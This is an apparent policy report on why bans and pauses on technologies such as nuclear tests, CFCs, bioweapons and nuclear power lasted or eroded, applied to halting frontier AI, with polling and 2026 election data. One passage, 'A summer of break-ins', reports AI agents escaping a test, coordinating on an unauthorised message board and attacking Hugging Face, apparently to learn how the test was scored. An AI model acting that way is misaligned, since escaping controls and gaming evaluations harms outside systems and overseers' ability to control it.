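Protest returned as the Cold War ended. Harrison describes a movement in Soviet Kazakhstan, led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov, that forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests scheduled for 1989. The test site, the largest in the Soviet Union, closed two years later. Congress suspended American testing in 1992, and in 1996 governments finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids every nuclear explosion.

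The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of them have not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed without ratifying. India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, when opponents argued that rivals would cheat undetected. Even so, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, North Korea is the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in September 2017.

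Self-interest explains much of this restraint. The United States has conducted more than half of the roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions in history, so it already has the data that newer nuclear powers want, and it can check its warheads with computer simulations. Specialists interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) said that if America resumed full tests, other countries would do the same and get a chance to catch up. The treaty is not in force, but its monitoring network already operates, which also makes large tests hard to hide.

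The restraint has been under strain since 30 October 2025, when President Trump wrote that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary quickly denied any plan to resume them. In February 2026 a senior State Department official accused China of a secret test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. He said China had muffled it by decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the rock. China called the charge groundless.

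The evidence cannot settle whether China conducted a nuclear test. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the monitoring network recorded two tiny tremors twelve seconds apart, but that its head said it could reliably detect only explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more. Norwegian seismologists could neither confirm nor refute a test. An explosion in a hard-rock cavity looks 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 400-ton test might resemble one of 10 or 20 tons. Sensitive instruments can sometimes detect blasts that small at a known test site, but may not be able to tell them from earthquakes. Tests of this size are still useful for trying out some weapon designs.

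The 1996 treaty provides for short-notice inspections, which might resolve this kind of dispute, but they cannot begin until the treaty takes effect. The accuser and the accused are both among the countries preventing that. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) proposes voluntary checks at former test sites in the meantime. American officials have also been pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

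By late September 2026 the United States had not tested a nuclear weapon and Trump had not repeated his threat. On 30 September it set off a chemical explosion in a Nevada tunnel, which NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of American warheads, said would help it detect decoupled nuclear tests. In November, Trump, Xi and Putin pledged to talk about nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control negotiations, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The largest powers have now gone about thirty years without testing, but any one of them could probably end the halt for all of them.

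### How the ozone treaty changed what companies wanted

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that do not burn and are barely toxic, which made them ideal for refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. One chlorine atom can then destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

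Environmental groups called for boycotts before anyone had measured any loss of ozone, and many Americans stopped buying sprays that contained CFCs. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would remove CFCs from its products. Other companies switched to propane and butane, which were cheaper, or sold pumps and roll-on deodorants. The American government banned nearly all CFC sprays in 1978, and Sweden, Norway and Canada took similar steps. Harrison guesses that protest made these national bans 5 to 25 percentage points more likely.

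The bans held down CFC production for only a few years. Refrigeration, foam and electronics used more CFCs every year, and by the mid-1980s world production was close to its 1974 level. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for substitutes around 1980 because nobody would pay more for them while CFCs stayed legal. European governments with large producers of their own resisted stricter rules.

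In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. This "ozone hole" alarmed the public, though researchers were still arguing about its cause when diplomats completed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The protocol required richer countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by 1999. Its members could tighten those limits by a vote that bound all of them, without a new round of ratification. They used this power in 1990 to set a 2000 deadline for ending CFC use, and in 1992 to move the deadline to 1996.

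The Montreal Protocol made it costly for countries to stay out. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members and, later, products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Each new member shrank the market open to non-members. South Korea, whose economy depended on exporting manufactured goods, joined in 1992. Trade law had failed to get genetically modified crops into European shops, but in this case governments wrote trade restrictions to support a ban.

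Poorer countries had another objection. China and India wanted refrigerators for hundreds of millions of people and saw no reason to pay for damage that rich countries had caused. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members created a fund to cover the added cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion in projects.

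The companies' interests changed as well. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, and in 1986 the company came out in favour of international limits. It could make the substitutes, which sold for more and which smaller rivals would struggle to produce. Cheap substitutes for sprays had existed from the start, but DuPont had stopped looking for ones that would work in refrigerators and air conditioners until the threat of regulation gave it a reason to resume. Sceptics of the protocol as a precedent are therefore partly wrong when they say, as they often do, that it succeeded because a substitute happened to be available. Still, DuPont's chemists had a fair idea of which molecules to try, and customers wanted their food kept cold and had no need for CFCs in particular.

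Smugglers still brought large amounts of CFCs into the United States in the 1990s, where taxes and shortages had raised the price. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of the main CFCs had been rising since about 2012, although countries claimed to have almost stopped making it. Air samples from South Korea and Japan helped researchers trace around half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. The protocol had no inspectors to send into those factories, but gas that escapes into the air can be detected and traced to its source, as fallout from nuclear tests was.

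Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, which has ended nearly all production of the chemicals it first covered. Scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover in about forty years. Of the three agreements, the protocol comes closest to a durable halt in production.

### A ban that nobody could check

President Nixon gave up biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty required it. His advisers considered them slow and unpredictable, and America had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. His advisers also feared that a cheap weapon of mass killing would help poorer countries more than the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It has no end date and bans developing, making and stockpiling such weapons, a broader ban than any in the test ban treaties.

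The Biological Weapons Convention also has no inspections. A government that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Checking compliance would have been hard in any case, since the tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax.

Around 1973, soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that hid much of a growing weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth, but some respected Western scientists found the official story plausible. Outsiders proved it false only in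 the 1990s, when they mapped the victims and found that most had been directly downwind of the plant.

The outside world learned the size of the Soviet programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said after moving to America that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, nobody could prove them wrong. The convention did not make cheating riskier, but it did make it more tempting, because a secret Soviet arsenal was worth more if the Americans really had disarmed.

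Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspectors would miss real weapons work while exposing the secrets of its drug companies and defence laboratories. In September 2025 Trump told the UN that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. The State Department has judged for several years that Russia and North Korea still have offensive programmes.

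Because of the Biological Weapons Convention, no government now openly claims a right to such weapons, and a state that wants them has to bear the expense of secrecy and the risk of defectors. But a ban can formally remain in force for half a century while one of its main parties ignores it. Training an AI model releases nothing into the air that other countries could measure, so a treaty that relied on promises alone would resemble this convention more than the Montreal Protocol.

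### What the public added

Fear of fallout put the test ban on the agenda and helps explain why governments ended atmospheric tests first. Their strong desire for a treaty had other causes. Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and his advisers hoped a ban would stop China from getting the bomb or at least isolate it. Khrushchev feared a West German bomb and was quarrelling with Mao. These motives kept the talks going through years of failure, and they mattered especially on the Soviet side, where voters could not punish their leaders.

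Public pressure had a clearer effect on ozone policy, though mostly at the beginning. Shoppers were buying fewer CFC sprays before the law restricted them. Campaigners then sued the Environmental Protection Agency to make it consider further limits, so American companies faced possible national rules that wouldn't bind their foreign rivals. By 1987 the American government had its own reasons to act. The agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol's benefits to the country would be more than a hundred times its costs, mainly because it would prevent deaths from skin cancer. It also estimated that the benefits would have far exceeded the costs even if the United States had cut CFCs alone. Harrison credits protest with only 1 to 10 percentage points of the stricter international rules after 1990.

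Public pressure contributed less to the Biological Weapons Convention than to the other agreements. Americans were angry about chemical weapons in the late 1960s, after thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah, and scientists petitioned against both chemical and biological weapons. But Nixon's own advisers did not value the biological weapons he gave up. Soviet citizens did not know about their country's programme, so they could not protest against it. Even the families in Sverdlovsk whose relatives it had killed did not know the cause.

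Governments have also refused agreements that would lock in one side's advantage. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites an argument that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Protest in one country cannot create that kind of shared interest between rival governments.

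A national ban can change what a country's companies ask for. American CFC makers accepted a treaty partly because they expected limits at home and wanted foreign competitors to face them too. A national halt on frontier AI could give OpenAI and Anthropic the same reason to want their Chinese rivals bound. But DuPont had another product to sell in place of CFCs, and AI companies may have no similar substitute for frontier models.

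## What separates the halts that lasted from those that eroded?

The ozone treaty has trade penalties behind it and every member of the United Nations inside it. The American ban on supersonic flight over land rests on one agency's rule, yet it has lasted fourteen years longer. Legal strength clearly doesn't explain everything. Seven conditions come up repeatedly in the histories of these halts:

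- Fear renewed: after the halt began, an accident or scandal brought the danger back to public attention.
- Substitute: people could get most of the benefit another way.
- Gains dispersed: no strong group stood to profit much from ending the halt.
- Early stage: the technology had few users when the halt began.
- Visible: only a few actors could break the halt, and others would notice.
- Abroad: other countries agreed with the halt or did not care about it.
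- Entrenched: a constitution, treaty or similar obstacle made repeal hard.

| Case | Years | Status in December 2026 | Fear renewed | Substitute | Gains dispersed | Early stage | Visible | Abroad | Entrenched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric nuclear tests, 1963– | 63 | In force | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Supersonic flight over US land, 1973– | 53 | Repeal proposed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
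| Biological weapons, 1975– | 51 | In force, broken in secret | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Nuclear power, Austria, 1978– | 48 | In force | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CFCs, 1987– | 39 | In force | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear power, Italy, 1987–2026 | 39 | Return approved | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| New reactors, US, 1978–2013 | 35 | Ended | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
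| All nuclear tests by the largest powers, 1996– | 30 | Holding, under strain | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Human cloning, 1997– | 29 | Holding | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Modified crops, Europe, 1998– | 28 | Holding for transgenic crops | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Nuclear power, Belgium, 2003–25 | 22 | Repealed | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
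| Nuclear power, Germany, 2011– | 15 | In force | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outdoor geoengineering, 2011– | 15 | Weakening | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Edited embryos, 2015– | 11 | Holding, one known violator | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Nuclear power, Taiwan, 2017– | 9 | Voters backed ending it | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
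| New reactors, Switzerland, 2017– | 9 | In force, vote due in 2027 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Modified crops, Brazil, 1998–2005 | 7 | Legalised | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nuclear test pause, 1958–61 | 3 | Broken | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Risky virus research, US funding, 2014–17 | 3 | Lifted | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
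| Risky virus research, US funding, 2025– | 1 | Replaced by a funding ban | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Under 1 | Lifted | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |

These entries are judgements, and a careful reader could dispute many of them, especially the ones marked "partly". Human challenge trials are missing because ethics committees limited them without stopping them. Fourteen of the halts lasted at least ten years, four ended sooner, and the other three are too recent to classify.

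### Two conditions that look necessary

Eleven of the fourteen long halts had a good substitute for what was halted, and the other three had a partial one. None of the four short halts had a good one. The two limits on nuclear testing make the closest comparison, because the same governments adopted both within five years. The 1958 pause stopped all tests, while the 1963 treaty still allowed underground ones. However, cheating on the treaty was also easier to detect.

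A halt can also erode when the substitute gets worse. Italy, Belgium and Taiwan replaced nuclear power partly with imported gas, which was tolerable until Russia's invasion of Ukraine made it expensive and unreliable. Repeal followed. As Harrison points out, the same shock did not save Germany's last three reactors, and by then the Greens were in government. A price shock makes repeal much more likely, but repeal still needs politicians who want it.

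A halt also works in practice only if violations are visible. The ban on biological weapons has been in force for 51 years, but the Soviet Union ignored it for much of that time. In Brazil, the violators were thousands of farmers planting smuggled seed, too many to prosecute. By contrast, nobody can build a nuclear power station in secret. AI Impacts found that social norms were strongest when they backed up enforceable rules. It suggests that a drug company that infected volunteers with covid in defiance of regulators might not have survived, but the threat of such disgrace deters only people who expect to be found out.

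### Conditions that help

Dispersed gains are nearly necessary for a lasting halt. Germany's is the only long halt that clearly lacked them. The 2010 decision to extend the reactors' lives had offered the power companies about €73 billion in extra profit, according to Harrison, and they lost it within a year. Dispersed gains were not enough to sustain the 2014 pause on virus research, which ended in three years although no industry was waiting to profit. AI Impacts considers the dispersal of gains the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars to the world, but no company could collect the money, so perhaps nobody was strongly tempted to pursue it.

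Halting a technology early helps less than one might expect. Three of the four short halts concerned technologies with few users, while the halt on CFCs lasted even though they were in millions of refrigerators. Scientists have unusual influence at an early stage, which makes a halt easier both to start and to end. For years climate scientists hardly wrote about geoengineering. Then the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and AI Impacts reports that the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years.

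Renewed fear accompanied six of the long halts and none of the short ones. Part of that difference arises because a forty-year halt leaves more time for an accident to happen. Fear seems to matter most when people are giving up something valuable. The Fukushima accident preserved Italy's nuclear ban in 2011, when the government was trying to end it, whereas the limits on supersonic flight and cloning lasted without renewed fear. Accidents also get credit for trends they did not start. Hultman and Koomey calculate that 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before Three Mile Island.

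Europe's freeze on genetically modified crops didn't need other countries' agreement, and it survived a lawsuit from three large exporters. Scientists in every country observed the recombinant DNA pause, but their agreement wasn't enough to prolong it. International agreement matters more when a foreign rival could gain an advantage, as in nuclear testing.

Entrenchment was missing from all four short halts, but also from five of the long ones. Austria did not give its nuclear ban constitutional rank until 21 years after the referendum, when hardly anyone wanted to repeal it, so the legal protection was partly a result of the ban's popularity. Constitutional protection alone also can't make a halt last. The United States put its ban on alcohol into the Constitution in 1919 and repealed it in 1933.

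### Why some halts outlast the alarm

In 1972 Anthony Downs, an American economist, described a cycle in public attention. Experts worry about a problem before most people have heard of it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are at first enthusiastic about solving the problem. Once they discover what they would have to give up to solve it, their interest declines, and the problem attracts attention only occasionally after that. If halts depended only on public alarm, most would end within a few years.

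Government activity does not fall as fast as public concern. Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the American federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Activity in most policy areas peaked and then fell, usually during or just after the peak of public concern. But in five areas where they could compare the years before and after, activity was on average 66 percent higher afterwards. Agencies created in response to public alarm have staff, budgets and legal duties, and they keep working after press coverage fades.

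Those agencies have good reason to be cautious. AI Impacts notes that people blame a regulator for approving something that goes wrong, but give little credit for an approval that goes well and rarely blame anyone for a benefit that never arrived. Nobody at the FAA lost a job because Americans could not fly from New York to Los Angeles in two hours. The imbalance weakens when the people who lose out know who they are. Infertile couples could tell politicians exactly how a ban on IVF would harm them, but a farmer whose yields might have been higher usually can't point to a specific loss.

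Halts can also make a technology less attractive by keeping its costs high. Manufacturers normally learn as they produce, so each doubling of total output cuts the unit cost by a roughly constant percentage. AI Impacts argues that American reactors followed this pattern until about 1970, when opposition and regulation slowed construction and therefore learning. South Korea's falling reactor costs support this argument, but France's rising costs count against it, since they show that experience does not guarantee lower costs. Even so, losing experience probably does keep costs high.

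Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* argues that self-reinforcing processes, in which each step down a path makes it harder to turn back, are common in politics. One of his reasons, as summarised in the Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson’s Path Dependence)* (2008), is that political change depends on collective action. For most of the time the supersonic ban was in force, nobody had enough to gain from ending it to organise that action.

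The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain how a policy can be stable for decades and then change abruptly. People and institutions can attend to only a few issues at a time, so specialists run most policies undisturbed. In American nuclear power, one of their main examples, a small circle of officials, legislators and manufacturers controlled policy in the 1950s and presented the technology as a source of cheap, modern energy. Critics recast nuclear power as a safety issue and took it to courts, state governments and other committees of Congress, where that circle had less influence. The failed state ballot measures of 1976 suggest that much of this happened before most Americans turned against nuclear power.

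Public opinion hardened after policy had changed, and opponents stayed active after victories. Piazza and Perretti (2019) found that anti-nuclear protest increased when an American utility cancelled a reactor, apparently because success encouraged the activists. Eventually, though, a successful halt removes the accidents and building sites that people protest about. Alan Mazur, an expert on technological controversies quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1994), wrote that opposition to risky technologies "rises and falls with the volume of reporting."

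Public support can persist after attention fades. According to Resources for the Future's *Environment an Enduring Concern*, by the end of the 1970s Americans had largely stopped naming pollution as one of the country's biggest problems, but they still wanted the environment protected. Such passive support can sustain a law that nobody is attacking, but it is less clear that it can defeat a well-funded campaign for repeal.

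AI Impacts observes that most of the evidence on global pauses covers periods of about fifty years, and argues that an institution lasts longer only if the next generation comes to believe it is worth keeping. Italy's nuclear ban lacked that support, since young people were the most eager to end it.

### How reforms come undone

Most research on the durability of laws concerns American domestic policy. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, cite a study that found that a federal spending programme has about a 1 percent chance of being terminated in each of its first ten years, which means about nine in ten would survive the decade. But spending programmes have recipients who know they benefit and will defend them, such as retired Americans who receive a pension. With a halt, nobody can identify the people it has saved from an accident.

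Patashnik and Zelizer consider reforms most fragile when they take something from an organised group to give everyone a small or uncertain benefit, as a halt does. Enthusiasm fades after the law passes, just as the groups that lost are preparing to challenge it. If the law began in a crisis, opponents can also argue that the crisis is over, as they did with nuclear power once memories of Chernobyl and Fukushima had faded.

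In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik recommends protecting a reform by breaking up the arrangement that supported the old policy. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also scheduled the abolition of the board that had protected them from competition, so they had no friendly agency to return to. The tax reform of 1986 closed loopholes but left Congress's procedures for writing tax law intact, and lobbyists soon won new loopholes. By this standard, Germany's nuclear exit is strong even though any majority in parliament could repeal the law, because the owners are demolishing the plants and no longer want to run them. Europe's crop freeze never weakened Monsanto in the Americas, but it left the company with few European customers who would lobby for it.

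Patashnik and Zelizer also warn that laws passed by narrow margins are more likely to be changed later, but the halts don't fit this well. Austria's ban on nuclear power won by one percentage point and has lasted 48 years, while Italy's parliament approved a return to nuclear power fifteen years after 94 percent of voters had rejected one. The margin of the first vote seems to matter less than whether anyone influential still wants the technology.

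### How much did protest change?

Protest is the one form of backlash whose effect somebody has tried to quantify. Harrison looked for technologies that resembled AI in who was developing them and why, and in why people wanted to restrain them. He kept the cases that had a protest movement and estimated, for each, how many percentage points protest added to the chance of the outcome.

| Outcome | Harrison's estimate, in percentage points |
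|---|---|
| More ambitious British climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of the SCoPEx geoengineering test | 30–60 |
| European freeze on modified crops | 30–50 |
| Reagan's turn towards nuclear arms control, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Germany's nuclear exit | 10–30 |
| Cancellation of the SPICE geoengineering test | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFC sprays, 1970s | 5–25 |
| The arms treaties that followed Reagan's turn | 5–15 |
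| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandoning its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter ozone rules from 1990 | 1–10 |

An estimate of 30 to 50 percentage points for the crop freeze could mean, for example, that protest raised the chance of a freeze from 40 percent to between 70 and 90 percent. Harrison first defined his measure as 100 percent minus the chance of the outcome without protest. A reader, Jobst Heitzig, objected that this exaggerates protesters' influence by treating the outcome as certain once people had protested, and Harrison revised the definition.

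He spent two to five hours on most cases and says he may have missed important factors. He also discloses that he has taken part in AI protests. The crop estimate is more trustworthy because his longer study, *Go Mobilize?*, took 70 to 80 hours and included a survey of six historians. It found that between 1996 and 1999 opposition to modified crops rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. The protests were mostly small. They worked partly because Green parties held office in several countries and partly because national governments could block approvals, so campaigners had to win over only some of them. Activists also tore up experimental plots, which made research more expensive, and the number of European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

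Harrison's figure for Germany looks low, given the evidence that public hostility closed profitable reactors, partly because it estimates the effect of protest, and much of that hostility reached Angela Merkel through elections. Germany had also legislated a phase-out in 2002, so a later government might have closed the reactors anyway. *How long do policy changes matter?* explains that a law's effect generally depends on whether it would have passed anyway and whether it is later repealed. None of Harrison's numbers covers repeal.

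### Too few cases, and too similar

The twenty-one rows are weaker evidence than they seem. Seven concern nuclear power in countries that reacted to the same accidents and the same rise in gas prices. Historians also write more about halts that somebody noticed, so the most successful protests may be missing, as one reader told Harrison. Research on lasting reforms has a similar flaw. Patashnik and Zelizer quote a complaint that scholars mostly study laws that built their own support, which makes it hard to learn why others did not.

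The conditions also tend to occur together. A technology at an early stage has few users, so no strong group depends on it, and whatever people used before is still available as a substitute. The supersonic airliner met all of these conditions, so no comparison can show which of them kept the ban in place. CFCs and German reactors are more informative because both were widely used and had powerful owners, though both also had good substitutes. The table contains no halt of ten years or more on something that people used widely and could not replace.

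## How strong is the opposition to frontier AI, and what has it won?

Opponents of AI have done much better at the ballot box than the anti-nuclear movement did at a similar stage. In 1976, voters in seven American states refused to restrict nuclear power. On 3 November 2026, American communities voted on 41 local measures about data centres, and the industry lost 40. But those votes were only about data centres. In polls about AI development itself, far more Americans want it slowed than stopped.

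### Five polls and five questions

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) gathers five national polls from 2026, each with a differently worded question.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question, in brief | Result | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly | 64% | 54% |
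| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US AI companies do about the speed of research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down | 68% (both answers) | 41% (both answers) |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should US companies stop or slow down developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, keep the current pace or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down | Not published | Not published |
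| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast | 76% | 54% |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly | 82% | 59% |

In the CBS poll, 55 percent said companies should "stop" or "slow down," compared with 77 percent in the Quinnipiac poll. The wording probably explains most of the gap, since sampling error was only about three points in each poll and opinion rarely moves that far in the week or so between them. In Quinnipiac's version, companies would stop or slow down only until someone could evaluate the safety of their systems. That condition makes stopping sound prudent and the current pace sound like going ahead without checking. Only 14 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents chose the current pace, compared with 37 percent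 of CBS's. Support for slowing down was almost the same in both polls, but support for stopping was 12 percent in the CBS poll and 30 percent in Quinnipiac's.

Neither poll asked about a durable halt, which would have no fixed end date. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 percent endorsed a stop that would end after a safety evaluation, which might take months. The CBS poll's 12 percent is probably closer to the real support for an open-ended halt, though CBS did not say how long development would stop.

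The best polling evidence for a larger number comes from Blue Rose Research, which asked just over 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies hope for. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 58 percent would push a button to stop AI from advancing and 45 percent wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist. Twenty percent welcomed a world without work, and 65 percent rejected it. Teslo concludes that many people dislike what the companies would call success, as well as the possible disasters. If that is right, better safety testing would not satisfy them. But I would not treat the 58 percent as support for a particular law, because pushing a button works instantly and requires no sacrifice, whereas a real halt would need inspectors, would put some people out of work and might leave China ahead.

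Democrats were more worried than Republicans in all four polls that published a breakdown by party. In three of them, most Republicans also thought AI was moving too fast. The fourth, the CBS poll, was the only one that asked about a remedy, and only 41 percent of Republicans wanted companies to stop or slow down. Republicans can think AI is moving too fast and still fear losing to China more. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competition with countries like China highly important, according to Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

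The same poll shows where the parties agree. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Roughly half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party would handle it better.

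### Opinion in other countries

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI. In a 25-country survey that the Pew Research Center published in 2025, half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The median across all the countries was 34 percent, and the share in South Korea was 16 percent.

Pew did not survey China, but the polling company Ipsos did in 2024. It found that 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the population, and people there may be wary of criticising a technology their government promotes. Even so, neither China nor South Korea shows much sign of an opposition that could force a halt. Both governments would need a motive other than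 public opposition to join an international agreement, as the Soviet Union did for the test ban.

### A summer of break-ins

OpenAI agents broke out of a closed test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored. That made the attack less sinister than it first sounded, but OpenAI's controls had still failed. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said the company took nearly two weeks to notice, and published some of the agents' messages, including "We should obey collective". Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had broken into outside systems.

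These focusing events were unusual because the companies themselves reported much of what went wrong and nobody is known to have died, which makes them more like Three Mile Island than Chernobyl.

Public hostility to AI was already strong before the attack on Hugging Face. In January, six months earlier, Fox News found that 59 percent of respondents said AI was moving too quickly. In 2023, a YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that 72 percent of voters preferred slower AI development. Pew found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and then stayed at about half through 2025.

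Comparing Fox's January poll with AP-NORC's in September suggests that any increase between them came mainly from Democrats. The Republican share was 54 percent in both polls, while the Democratic share rose from 64 to 76 percent. This is only weak evidence because the questions and samples differ, but it fits the politics of that autumn.

### Amodei's call and Trump's refusal

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a limited slowdown in September, and others in the industry have called for more oversight. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, lists Sam Altman and Elon Musk among the technology leaders whose calls put them at odds with Trump. Leading companies rarely ask for limits on their own product, though DuPont did so with CFCs.

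Trump refused, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", though he allowed that "we can put guardrails". He said critics of AI included "a lot of negative forces". On 22 September he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

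Democrats "seized on" his refusal as a line of attack in the midterm campaign, according to a Washington Post report cited by Hendrix. That won the opposition powerful allies, but it also made Republican voters more likely to see a slowdown as a Democratic cause.

### What happened in November

The biggest upset was in Texas, where the Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott, ending more than three decades of Republican governors. She had promised an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the legislature protected Texans. Bickerton (2026), in *Texas hits brakes on data centers*, quotes her complaint that the centres were "guzzling up all our water, guzzling up all our electricity" while residents had no say. She also wants developers to hire union workers and stop using non-disclosure agreements. James Talarico, who won the Texas Senate race, wants to end a sales tax exemption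 for data centres that could cost the state about $3.3 billion.

In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him. Ohio also held 21 of the 41 local votes. According to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five other places, including Granville and Piqua, banned them outright. Several of the Ohio measures passed with more than 70 percent of the vote. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was about 76 times the 25-megawatt limit, so the partial bans would exclude any site built to train a leading model.

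Elsewhere, Illinois had seven measures, some only advisory. A Wisconsin measure requires voters to approve any development costing more than $450 million. The industry's one success was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centres.

The opposition is weaker than the result of 40 out of 41 suggests, because opponents often choose where to hold such votes and have little reason to collect signatures in a town that wants the tax revenue. But hostility was not confined to the towns that voted. A statewide poll by Bowling Green State University in October found that 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

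The issue also helped candidates in other states. Democrats won control of Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity prices, for the first time since 1996. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, reports that the new Democratic governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas had all promised moratoria on construction. Governor Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire, a Republican facing a hard race, adopted the idea and won re-election.

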